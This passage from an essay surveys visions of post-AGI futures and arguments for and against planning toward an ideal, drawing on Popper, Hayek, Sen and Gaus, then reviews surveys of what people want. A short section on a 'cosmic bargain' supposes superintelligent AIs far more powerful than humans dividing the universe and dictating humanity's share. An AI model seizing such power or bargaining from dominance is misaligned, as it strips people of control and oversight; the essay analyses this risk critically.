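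*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups the present-day successors of this idea as "liberal pluralism". Their central principle is that nobody may impose an ideal on others, not even a superintelligent AI that is sure it has found the right values. This principle would still allow everybody to freely choose the same way of life.

Nozick's communities can refuse newcomers, so a person might be free to leave but have nowhere to go, which would make the right to leave worth little. He acknowledged that children are a special difficulty, since they need to know what alternatives exist. Digital minds would be a harder case, because a community could design them never to want to leave, however badly their lives went. To prevent this, the framework would have to control what kinds of mind anyone may create. Even for humans, leaving could mean an interstellar journey so long that the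 destination would have changed beyond recognition by the time they arrived.

The strongest objections would come from people who think some practices are wrong wherever they happen. Societies already argue over whether to intervene in religious schooling or family life, and whether doing so protects individuals or disrespects their community. If a framework never allowed intervention, people who could not leave their community would be left without help, but frequent intervention would impose an ideal, which the framework was meant to avoid.

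Variety could also disappear without coercion. If two communities start at the same size and one grows by 1% a year while the other stays the same, the first will contain more than 99% of their combined population after 500 years.

### Rules that keep other rules changeable

To protect the right to leave, the framework needs an enforcer stronger than any community, and nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. Liberal countries already accept the state as such an enforcer. Once very capable AI arrives, the enforcer might have to restrain communities and machines of vastly unequal power.

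Viatopia has a similar problem. MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, but he also wants arrangements that nobody can easily overturn. A faction that can abolish these arrangements can close off everyone else's options, but if nobody can abolish them, society has locked something in.

A compromise is to let people change the basic rules only with broad agreement. Much then depends on how broad that agreement must be. Suppose that once every 25 years a society considers repealing its ban on permanent rules, and each time there is a 5% chance that a panic or a power-hungry faction will get it repealed. The ban then has a 13% chance of surviving 1,000 years. A stricter procedure that cut the chance of repeal each time to 0.1% would raise the ban's chance of surviving to 96%. But if the ban proved to be a mistake, and the stricter procedure gave reformers only a 1% chance at each attempt,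 they would wait about 2,500 years on average to repeal it.

Germany's 1949 constitution combines the two approaches. It forbids legislators from passing amendments that would undermine human dignity or abolish the division into federal states, but its last article allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution in its place.

Such a balance may be harder to keep in future. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns that anything hard enough to change becomes locked in, and that very capable AI would plausibly narrow the gap between being hard to change and being locked in. One likely reason is that human officials retire, change their minds or refuse to fire on a crowd, while AI enforcers might apply the original rules indefinitely.

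The survey still favors taking the risk. It argues that if society must lock something in, it should be the framework that leaves the most options open, because people could recover more easily if that choice proved wrong than if they had spread the wrong values across the universe. This is a good argument for choosing pluralism over any fixed ideal, but pluralism also rules some futures out. A world where nobody raises animals for meat would require everyone to choose it or some people to be forced. And if a community uses its freedom to create suffering, correcting this later does not help those who have already suffered.

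### Dividing the universe

Stratified Utopia is a more detailed proposal similar to Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a trade in which most people keep the Milky Way and a minority takes the other galaxies. It arranges the universe in nested shells around the Earth. The inner shells serve "mundane" values, such as family, parties and sacred places, which need only nearby resources. The outer shells serve "exotic" values, such as producing as much happiness as possible, which need vast resources but not particular places. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* reports the hope that both sides could get about 99% of what they want. The allocation could come from a market, a negotiation or even an autocrat with mixed preferences.

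The plan depends on the two kinds of value staying distinct. If a population began with one star and grew by 1% a year, with each person using the same amount, it would need 100 billion stars after about 2,500 years. That is roughly a low estimate of the number in the Milky Way. Even if people were content with the inner shells at first, their descendants might not be, and a border drawn now would bind those descendants without their consent.

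Humans and superintelligent AIs could also divide the universe between them. Under what the survey calls a cosmic bargain, humanity would accept a limited part in return for survival and enough room to flourish. The AIs would need a reason to agree and to keep their word. They might want humans to release them, or want other powerful beings to see that they honour their deals.

Humans might not be able to trust such an offer, though, because they cannot tell whether an AI will keep the bargain unless they can read its intentions. If they could read them that well, they could probably build an AI that shared their goals, and would not need to bargain. Once the AIs were far more powerful, humans could do little more than accept whatever share the AIs offered.

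### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He called these wishes coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would look for points where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed and there was no strong disagreement.

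Yudkowsky meant this as a first step rather than a final plan for the universe. The AI would find out what humanity wanted to happen next, which might be a different procedure. It would need strong agreement before taking positive action but much less to rule out something people would predictably regret. If it found too little agreement, it would visibly halt. A "Last Judge" could also veto the result before anything irreversible happened.

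Someone would still have to choose the starting point, including whether animals and digital minds count. People also could not easily check the answer, because an AI that had subtly misread their wishes might produce an equally persuasive one. The halt helps only if the AI detects that it has failed to find agreement.

The result may also depend on the path reflection takes. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* points out that a person who reads world history before philosophy may reach different conclusions from someone who reads philosophy first, even with perfect memory and enormous intelligence. The commenter also compares reflection to finding the prime factors of a huge number. Someone could search for a century with the best method they know and still miss a factor, or a hypnotist could convince them of a false answer.

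Another commenter replied that a number has one correct factorisation whether or not anyone finds it, but there may be no correct values apart from those a person reaches through reflection they endorse. If so, the AI would partly create the preferences it was looking for. Two versions of the procedure could then lead humanity to different futures with no detectable error in either version.

A decentralised version would give each person an AI that worked out their wishes and negotiated with other people's AIs. No single machine would decide for humanity, but the negotiations might fail to correct a moral error that everyone shared. It would also be hard to tell whether an AI was representing its owner's preferences or shaping them.

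### Getting there

The survey's criticism that most visions skip the transition applies to all these targets, though in different ways. A framework needs an enforcer in place before any community or AI becomes too strong to restrain. A division of resources needs parties who can still hold one another to the terms. Coherent extrapolated volition needs builders who get the method right and aren't stopped by rivals before they finish. Even a waystation such as the long reflection needs a transition, because society would first have to reach it.

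The timing relative to superintelligence matters a great deal. Ord said that he had always imagined the long reflection happening before superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. Viatopia is a proposal for what comes after it. In the interview, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill opposed the pauses on training new AI models that campaigners were then proposing. He argued that less careful companies would catch up while everyone stockpiled chips, so progress would be faster than before if someone broke the pause. He supports slowing down once AI begins to automate AI research, and calling an international convention at that point to plan for the coming year or years. The delegates would have far less time than Ord's thousands of years.

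Some of these targets could be pursued in sequence. For example, after a period of reflection, people could choose the starting point for an extrapolation procedure or the terms of a division. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also recommends early work on tools that help people forecast, reason and negotiate, because nearly every vision depends on them.

Even with such tools, people would still have to decide who should hold power in the meantime. The survey suggests that people's preferences among these visions depend heavily on which danger they fear most. Someone worried about engineered pandemics may accept a few strong authorities, while someone who fears permanent tyranny will want many independent ones. They could agree on the same waystation and still disagree about who should run it.

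## Arguments for and against planning towards an ideal

Pursuing a finished utopia, a waystation or a procedure for deciding later means letting a distant goal influence choices made today. Many philosophers and economists think this is a mistake. Some fear that distant goals lead to tyranny, some doubt that anyone knows enough to choose them well, and others think people can improve society without them.

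### Popper's argument against blueprints

Popper traces utopian planning to an argument that he thinks looks obvious but is wrong. According to this argument, an action is rational if it serves an end. Anyone who wants to act rationally in politics must therefore first decide what the ideal state is, draw up a blueprint of it and of the route there, and judge every measure by whether it follows that route.

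Popper objects that reaching an ideal takes a long time, and that the upheaval along the way changes what people want. If planners revise the goal, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the new one, and they could continue this way indefinitely without making progress. To keep the goal fixed, they have to suppress criticism and, as far as possible, even the memory of rival ideals.

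Planners who silence their critics stop hearing about what is going wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper expected every large plan to have unforeseen effects that would force the planners to improvise, which he called "unplanned planning". He also expected planners to try to remake people who did not behave as the plan required. Under piecemeal reform, a government changes one institution at a time, so it can see the effect of each change and correct its mistakes.

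In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) replies that much of this applies to ordinary politics too. Every government needs skilful leaders who can settle conflicts, and every long project needs successors who will continue it. He thinks Popper's case depends mostly on the claim that planners lack the necessary knowledge. Popper says they cannot have it, but his reason is that nobody has had enough practice, and more practice might fix that. Alexander nevertheless accepts that central planners lack the knowledge, because Soviet officials had decades of practice and still ordered coffins that nobody needed.

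Popper's objection is strongest against a complete and permanent ideal. A country that aims to end child poverty within 40 years doesn't have to silence anyone. If voters change their minds after 20 years, the children already helped are still better off. Changing goals partway is mainly a danger when the early steps are worth little unless society reaches the original goal.

### What planners cannot know

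Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because what people do depends partly on what they know, and nobody can predict what they will discover. To predict a discovery, someone would already have to know it.

The argument's premises are hard to fault, but they rule out only detailed forecasts of a future society, not goals that would remain worthwhile after many different discoveries. Someone in 1850 could not have predicted antibiotics, but could have predicted that cities with cleaner water would have less cholera, whatever doctors discovered later. The record of long-range forecasts offers some evidence of how often people can identify such goals.

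Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that planners lack even the knowledge that exists today, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know about their own machines, customers and local conditions. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know why. A planner would first have to gather all these people's knowledge, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived.

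Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered among many people is a strong one against directing an economy from the centre, but people can set a goal without doing that. A government can limit a country's total emissions and let companies trade permits, so that those with the cheapest ways of cutting emissions make the largest cuts. The argument is a stronger objection to setting a goal if the knowledge needed to choose that goal is scattered as well.

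*Optimization and its Discontents*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, criticises MacAskill's "saturationism", a theory of value on which similar lives add less and less to the value of a future, up to a ceiling. MacAskill developed it because adding up wellbeing seems to favour a universe filled with trillions of copies of whichever life scores highest. The essay agrees that varied lives are better than copies, but objects to the assumption that a theorist can derive the best future. It argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, and that those who will make the most important discoveries may not have been born yet.

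The essay also calls saturationism a case of what Popper called historicism. This seems wrong, because historicists believe that laws of history determine where society is going, whereas a ranking of futures doesn't predict which one will happen. The essay accepts that some futures are much better than others and that people may compare them. Its criticism also has little force against viatopia, which leaves the final society open. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that committing now to a particular vision would be a great mistake. The criticism is more damaging to precise estimates of how far a future falls short of the best one.

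The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials rarely choose goals before policies. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he described how they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, see what happens and repeat. They can agree on a policy without agreeing on its aims. In his example, American liberals supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives supported it to weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

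Muddling through lets people cooperate when they would never agree on an ideal. Both sides in the insurance case could get what they wanted, unlike the supporters of Mongin's bridge. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that small adjustments work well only if existing policies are roughly satisfactory and problems do not change much. If a problem is new, officials may have no reasonable policy to adjust.

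### Comparing two options without knowing the best

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two societies without knowing what a perfect one would be like, just as they can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is taller than both. Kamm (2011), in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, notes that Sen also accepts incomplete rankings. People can be sure that ending a famine would make a society more just even if they can't say which of two tax systems is fairer.

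Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises two objections. People rely, openly or not, on principles of full justice to compare complicated cases, such as two welfare states with different faults. They also need such principles to answer someone who denies that an injustice exists. For example, if a country has given women and men equal legal rights, people may disagree about whether any injustice remains until someone spells out what full equality would require.

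Both objections show that people need standards, but standards don't require a picture of an ideal society. A hospital inspector can apply rules about hygiene and waiting times without designing the perfect hospital. Sen's claim therefore still holds, and it supports testing a proposed future against a single baseline.

Even a correct picture of the ideal may be a poor guide. Sen observed that someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two least, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. The theorem of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, is a more general version of this point. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

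Suppose a single factory pollutes a town. If it sells Q units, buyers will pay 10 − Q for each. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 3 worth of damage. The net benefit to everyone, including the factory's owners, is 5Q − Q²/2. As a monopolist, the factory sells only 4 units to keep the price high, while competing firms would sell 8. A pollution tax of 3 per unit would reduce sales to 2.5 units under monopoly and 5 under competition. The table shows the net benefit in each case, treating the tax as money that moves from one person to another.

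| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 12 | 9.4 |
| Competition | 8 | 12.5 |

The best outcome combines competition with the tax. But if the town starts with an untaxed monopoly, taking either step alone makes things worse, because the monopolist's low output already limits pollution.

A reformer who follows Popper and deals with one problem at a time has the same difficulty. Monopoly and pollution are both evils, yet correcting either one alone does harm. Alexander argues that Popper offers a false choice between changing a single institution and rebuilding all of society. Reformers can instead tackle a group of connected problems together, as he thinks Franklin Roosevelt did with the New Deal and Clement Attlee did in Britain after the Second World War. In the example, they would introduce competition and the tax at the same time. They would still need to know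 which problems were connected, and Alexander admits that it is harder to win support for sweeping change in good times.

### Gaus's rugged landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus built a general account of this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), using a model from evolutionary biology. In a simple hypothetical case, five social arrangements in a row, each similar to its neighbours, score 4, 6, 5, 3 and 9 for justice. A society that starts at 4 and accepts only improvements will move to 6 and stop. To reach 9, it has to pass through 5 and 3. In the dilemma Gaus calls The Choice, a society can take the fairly certain gains nearby or give them up for an ideal that may not be as good as it looks.

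Whether a society should move towards a distant ideal depends partly on how sure it is of the ideal's value. Suppose its current arrangement is worth 6 per generation, and it estimates that a distant one is worth 9, but it must first spend one generation at an arrangement worth 5 and another at one worth 3. Over ten generations, staying put gives a total of 60. Moving gives 5 + 3 + (8 × 9) = 80 if the estimate is right. If the distant arrangement turns out to be worth only 4 and the society goes back the way it came, the total is 5 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 5 + (5 × 6) = 50.

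With these numbers, the journey is the better bet if the estimate has more than a one in three chance of being right. If society could not turn back, it would get only 40 in the bad case, and the chance would have to be above one in two. If it planned for only four generations, the chance would have to be above four in five. A long horizon and the ability to turn back therefore make it more reasonable to pursue an uncertain ideal.

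The totals don't show which generations are worse off. The first two generations live at 5 and 3 when they could have lived at 6, and they may all be dead before society reaches 9. Popper wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed" for a later one. Compared with staying at 6, this journey is not a Pareto improvement unless later generations compensate the earlier ones, for instance by repaying their debts.

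Planners are also likely to overestimate the value of the ideal they choose, even if they have no bias in its favour. Suppose 80 distant arrangements are all worth 5, and the planners' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be nearly 10 on average, because it belongs to the arrangement the planners overestimated most. They would need to lower that estimate before comparing it with the value of their present arrangement, which is 6.

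Gaus (2018) gives a more concrete example in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, adapting a model by the social scientist Scott Page. In the model, a society has to decide how to supply public goods, supply private goods, distribute income and allocate jobs. It can use a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote for each of these four tasks, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements.

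In the example, a bureaucracy supplies public goods and markets do everything else. A market socialist gives this arrangement a score of 50. Their ideal, which scores 100, keeps the market for private goods and uses democracy for the rest. Putting public goods to a vote would bring society closer to the ideal but might lower the score to 40, because incomes would still be unequal and the rich could influence the vote. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes would move society away from democracy but might raise the score to 60.

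Gaus then questions the socialist's certainty that the ideal deserves 100. Social scientists know a fair amount about markets for private goods, but very little about how four unfamiliar systems would work together. He expects people who got close to the ideal would drastically revise their opinion of it.

How often societies face The Choice depends on how much their institutions affect one another. If each institution contributed independently to how good a society is, every step towards the ideal would be an improvement, and reformers could reach it without knowing in advance what it was. At the other extreme, suppose there are ten institutions with two settings each, and changing any one of them gives society a new random score. On average, about 93 of the 1,024 arrangements would then be better than every arrangement one change away, and a reformer who made only one change at a time and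 accepted only improvements could get stuck at any of them.

Real societies presumably lie in between. Gaus cites fieldwork by the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that rules within institutions depend strongly on one another, so changing one rule can greatly change the outcome. This supports his view that stepwise reform can get stuck, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

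What counts as a neighbouring arrangement also depends on a person's outlook. Another socialist might see a bureaucracy that sets incomes as a step towards democratic control of the economy. For that person, the first step both improves society and brings it closer to the ideal. People with different outlooks can therefore find routes that others miss. But as the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) points out, members of a diverse society are also more likely to disagree about what they are looking for.

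Gaus's model sometimes favours trying something new. He describes a manufacturer that has most of its research teams make small improvements and a few work on radically new designs. A country could similarly let one city try an unfamiliar arrangement, so that the whole population did not have to live through the 3 to find out whether the 9 was real. The result might mislead, however, because the city would still rely on the country's existing markets, courts and schools.

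### What a distant goal can add

MacAskill wants a goal that sets priorities when very capable AI causes many large problems at once. Viatopia doesn't settle how to weigh faster cures against greater safety, but a distant goal can still help by drawing attention to decisions that people could not reverse later. A reformer with such a goal may deal with those decisions first, even if they hurt nobody yet, rather than start with whatever causes the most suffering now.

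The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* that some improvements make better ones harder to reach. Comparing two imperfect arrangements with each other, as Sen proposes, does not show which of them could lead to the best one. For example, if a country without health insurance subsidised plans that employers offer, many workers would benefit at once, but insurers and employees with good plans might then oppose a universal system.

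Suppose the subsidy raises the country's score to 7 permanently, while a modest public scheme raises it only to 6 but leaves open a later reform that would raise it to 9. If we ignore the time spent waiting, the public scheme is the better choice when the chance of achieving the later reform is above one in three. To make this judgement, the government needs only some idea of what each reform would rule out, not a complete picture of the ideal. But if Gaus is right that people cannot estimate distant arrangements reliably, they will also misjudge which gains are worth forgoing, and the mistake will harm those who go without insurance in the meantime.

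A shared goal can also help rivals coordinate. Suppose ten countries could each gain 5 from a joint project, but a country that joins gets nothing if any other stays out. A country that works alone gets 3. Joining makes sense only if the chance that all nine others will join is above 60%. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all nine will is 39%, so a sensible country stays out. If a public goal raises each country's chance to 95%, the combined chance is 63%, and joining becomes the better choice.

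People can coordinate on a goal if it is prominent enough for everyone to expect everyone else to pursue it, even if it is not a good goal. Countries can coordinate on an arms race this way. People pursuing a goal together also need to mean the same thing by it, or they will resemble Hayek's travellers, who set off together before agreeing where to go. Lindblom's officials avoid this problem by agreeing on the next step instead of a goal, but they could not start a project that is worthless until everyone has joined.

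### Where piecemeal reform and viatopia differ

Aiming for viatopia would often call for the same policies as piecemeal reform, such as preventing pandemics and wars. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists some areas that may be promising for improving the long-run future, including concentrated power, the governance of space and the rights of digital beings. The table shows what each approach might recommend in a few cases.

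| Decision | Piecemeal reform | Aiming for viatopia |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to prepare for pandemics | Yes, because people already suffer from disease | Yes, because a catastrophe could end most other possibilities |
| Whether to divide up resources in space | Wait until there is a dispute | Agree on temporary rules before anyone makes a permanent claim |
| Whether to give digital minds rights | Wait for evidence that they suffer | Decide how to settle the question before people create billions of them |
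| Whether to adopt a popular law that later governments could not repeal | Yes, if it relieves serious suffering | Only if people can add a way to change it |
| Whether to let one company control a powerful technology if it promises faster cures | Perhaps, with strong checks on the company | Probably not |

The two approaches may agree more often than the last row suggests. Popper thought the central question of politics was how to prevent bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and he favoured strong checks on power. A follower of his could reject the company's offer on those grounds alone. The approaches differ most clearly over irreversible decisions that have not yet harmed anyone.

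Waiting also harms people. If a government delays a cure to keep power dispersed, some patients will die whom the cure would have saved. Popper warned against letting dreams of a beautiful world distract people from those who "suffer here and now". Supporters of viatopia therefore have to show that the decision they want to postpone would be irreversible and that a less harmful safeguard would not work.

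### Whether the effort is worthwhile

MacAskill argues for working on the quality of the future by comparing the chance of survival, S, with the share of the best feasible value he expects if humanity survives, F. If S is 80% and F is 10%, which he says is close to his own view, removing all the risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk.

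In general, the ratio between the two possible gains is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the others show what happens if the future is likely to be better.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Possible gain from quality, divided by possible gain from survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
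| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

The ratio of the two gains depends heavily on F, the figure that the Cosmos Institute's criticism makes hardest to accept. Someone who expects to reach a common-sense utopia, and thinks it achieves 80% of what is possible, would find the two gains equal, while someone who thinks it achieves almost nothing would find a ratio in the thousands. They could disagree this much even if they agreed on every fact about what will happen.

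MacAskill adds that the worlds people manage to save may be worse than average, because a world that comes close to disaster is probably badly coordinated. If those worlds were worth 5% instead of 10%, removing all the risk would add only 1%, and the ratio would rise from 36 to 72. He also thinks fewer people work on the quality of the future than on preventing catastrophe, which nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid. But people may also neglect a problem because they have tried to solve it and failed, or because they cannot tell whether they are making progress.

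Nobody will solve either problem completely, so the ratio between the two possible gains doesn't show where an extra dollar would do more good. If a given budget could remove 1% of the risk to survival, it would raise S from 80% to 80.2% and add 0.02% of the best feasible value. The same budget would have to raise F from 10% to 10.025% to match this. Though that change seems tiny, no one knows how to measure it or whether a particular project would cause it.

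A project could also make the future worse. Suppose it has a 55% chance of raising F by 0.25 percentage points and a 45% chance of lowering it by the same amount. The expected gain is 0.025 points, so the project would only match the work on survival. If the chances were even, the expected gain would be zero, however large the possible gain and loss.

MacAskill calls this uncertainty about tractability the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that work on quality is about as important as work on survival, and he recommends finding out how much work on quality can achieve. That conclusion is reasonable given his figures, but it supports a modest research programme more clearly than a large campaign. He also says people should not abandon common sense when abstract arguments lead to harmful recommendations.

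Reforms whose results people can see within a few years avoid some of this uncertainty. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for such reforms without describing an ideal society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They call for serious reform of existing institutions and much more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

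In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat the slow trials as a problem to work on. They ask, for instance, what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures. Popper would probably have called this piecemeal engineering, since reformers could try each change separately and correct it if it failed.

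If institutions limit the pace, society's problems will arrive more gradually than MacAskill fears, and reformers will have more time to learn from their mistakes. But some decisions could still be permanent. A government that improves drug trials and prepares for cyberattacks may also sign a permanent treaty that gives a few countries most of the resources in space. Its officials could not learn by trial and error, so they would need some view of the long-run future before signing.

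## What people say they want from an ideal life and society

Officials who need a view of the long-run future could start by asking people what they want. Researchers have asked large international samples versions of this question. The answers can also be used to check the theoretical models' assumptions about what people want.

### How much of a good thing

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked 2,392 adults how much of various good things they would choose for themselves if they could have any amount. The participants lived in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. They rated their ideal health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 100 meant never feeling sad.

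Participants' average ratings were mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123. The median participant wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally, and only to 120 if a pill kept them young.

The median desired lifespan was 120 years, but 29% of participants wanted to live forever if they could stay young, so a society that planned for 120-year lives would disappoint them.

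The researchers expected people in "holistic" cultures to choose more moderate levels because the traditions that shaped these cultures, such as Buddhism and Confucianism, treat good and bad experiences as connected. The results fit this prediction, with an average rating of 74.4 in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, and 80.0 in the other places.

Participants also rated nine features of an ideal society in their own country, including freedom, morality, equality of opportunity and national security. Their ratings averaged 71.2 in the holistic cultures and 72.6 elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. A second study, with 5,650 people in 27 nations, also found a clear difference in what people wanted for themselves but no reliable difference in their overall ratings for society. However, people in the holistic cultures wanted somewhat less freedom and creativity in society.

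These results compare two groups of countries, but countries within each group differed widely, so the results do not mean that the world agrees about the ideal society. In the second study, the average rating for society ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines. The range for personal ideals was about as large, from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico.

Some of the variation may come from how people use rating scales. Hornsey and colleagues argue that this can't explain the difference in personal ideals, because people in holistic cultures also chose shorter lives when they could write in any number. They also suggest that participants may have found it harder to imagine a perfect society than a perfect life, which would make the ratings of society noisier and could hide real differences.

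Even the personal answers were not very stable. The median lifespan Peruvians wanted if they could stay young forever was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second. In China, it fell from about 200 to 120.

The participants were paid members of online panels, so the studies missed people without internet access. About 41% of participants in the first study had a higher-education degree. The second study included no Middle Eastern countries and only one African country, South Africa.

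### Why the same ratings can hide opposite choices

Hornsey and colleagues asked about each good separately, so nobody had to give up one to get more of another. Two people can give the same answers to such questions and still want opposite policies.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose 80 for freedom and 80 for security, but the two scores can total at most 130 in their country. Ana minds a missing point of freedom three times as much as a missing point of security, and the reverse is true for Ben. The table shows how far each option falls short for each of them.

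| Option | Freedom | Security | Ana's shortfall | Ben's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 50 | 50 | 120 | 120 |
| Ana's favourite | 80 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Ben's favourite | 50 | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Compromise | 65 | 65 | 60 | 60 |

Both would prefer any of the three plans to the present, so their matching ratings do show some agreement. But the ratings don't help in choosing among the plans. To compare the plans, researchers would have to ask how much security each person would give up for another point of freedom.

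People may also mean different things by the same word. The top of the morality scale was "absolute morality in all things". Two people could both choose 90 for their country while one imagines a society that forbids divorce and the other imagines one that treats divorced people kindly.

### How much money is enough

Paul Bain, a psychologist who worked on those studies, later investigated how much money people want. For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and then choose one of eight lotteries, all with the same chance of winning. The prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains that a lottery kept people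 from thinking about the long hours, risky investments or crime it might take to get rich.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that the share who chose the top prize ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia, and was 32% in the United States. Few people chose $1 billion, so the answers clustered between $1 million and $10 million and at the very top.

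If people meant what they said, their answers imply more than diminishing utility. Someone with the logarithmic utility in Drexler's model always gains from more money, so they would take the $100 billion if it cost nothing. A person who turns it down must think the extra money would be useless or make life worse, perhaps because of envy, danger or guilt. Most people would then be easier to satisfy than the rivals in Drexler's model.

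The people who chose $100 billion are harder to interpret, because they would pick the largest prize whether their utility was logarithmic or linear. A question about risk could distinguish the two. Given a choice between a certain $10 million and a 10% chance of $1 billion, a person of ordinary means with logarithmic utility would take the $10 million, while someone with linear utility would take the gamble, which is worth $100 million on average.

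Those who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, although most said they would spend it on themselves. When they ranked their values, they showed no more concern for other people's welfare than anyone else. This gives little support to Moorhouse and MacAskill's guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences, though wanting the top prize is only a rough sign of such preferences.

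People who want $100 billion would still rather have $10 million than an ordinary bank balance, so this minority does not prevent a broadly beneficial future. But they might keep competing after everyone else was content, and in some countries they are more than a third of the population.

### What economists objected

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain describes how economists responded. He is a party to the dispute and quotes his critics only briefly.

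The economist Richard Easterlin used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked participants which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as people's incomes rose, their wants rose equally, so on average they always wanted about two more goods than they had.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, argued that Easterlin had used selected parts of the data from these surveys, and they analysed all 11,865 participants. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer of them on average.

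Reviewers replied that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. This is a fair criticism, since someone who owns all ten may still want something else, but it applies just as much to Easterlin's conclusion. Bain adds that the surveys also included broader questions, and only about half of the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

Another objection was that a principle as basic to economics as unlimited wants should be rejected only on very strong evidence. Yet a journal editor, also an economist, told Bain that very few economists believe in it literally. Bain takes this as an admission that textbooks teach something their authors know to be false. A more charitable reading is that most economic models need only the weaker assumption that people would like somewhat more income than they have. The lottery answers are compatible with that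 assumption, because most people in the world have far less than $1 million.

Evidence on reported well-being also fits the weaker assumption. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries. They found that well-being rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income, as Drexler assumes, and they found no level at which it stopped rising. This does not contradict Bain and Bongiorno, since wants might run out only at a level of wealth that hardly anyone in the data had reached. Planners should probably treat logarithmic utility as the better-supported assumption for ordinary incomes, and satiation as a plausible guess about very high ones.

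The lottery also made one person rich while everyone else's wealth stayed the same. A winner with $10 million can hire a cook and a gardener partly because other people need the work. If everyone had $10 million, fewer people might take those jobs. Giving that sum to eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. To learn whether people would be satisfied in a rich society, researchers also need to know how much people care about being richer than others.

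### More for everyone or more than others

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds, and other researchers have since used the same design. In one version, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, you earn $50,000 a year in the first world and others earn $25,000, while in the second you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. A third of respondents chose the first world, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others. When all the incomes were four times as high, 48% chose it.

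Most of these surveys used small groups of students or other people who were easy to recruit. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) instead surveyed 1,552 people aged 18 to 75 across Germany, and let them state no preference. Respondents had to give up less income to be ahead. They chose between getting €3,000 a month when others get €2,000 and getting €4,000 when others get €6,000. Again, about a third (32.8%) chose to be ahead.

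The share was lower for leisure (25.3%) and debt (16.4%). Children's IQ was the only item for which more people chose a lead over others than a higher absolute level. In a future where parents can enhance their children, a general rise in intelligence would not satisfy parents who want their children to be ahead.

People may choose the smaller income for reasons unrelated to rank. To check, Behringer and colleagues asked participants how often they compared themselves with others. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose being ahead of others in income, housing wealth or their children's abilities, which suggests that many respondents were thinking about rank.

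Other researchers have reached somewhat different results:

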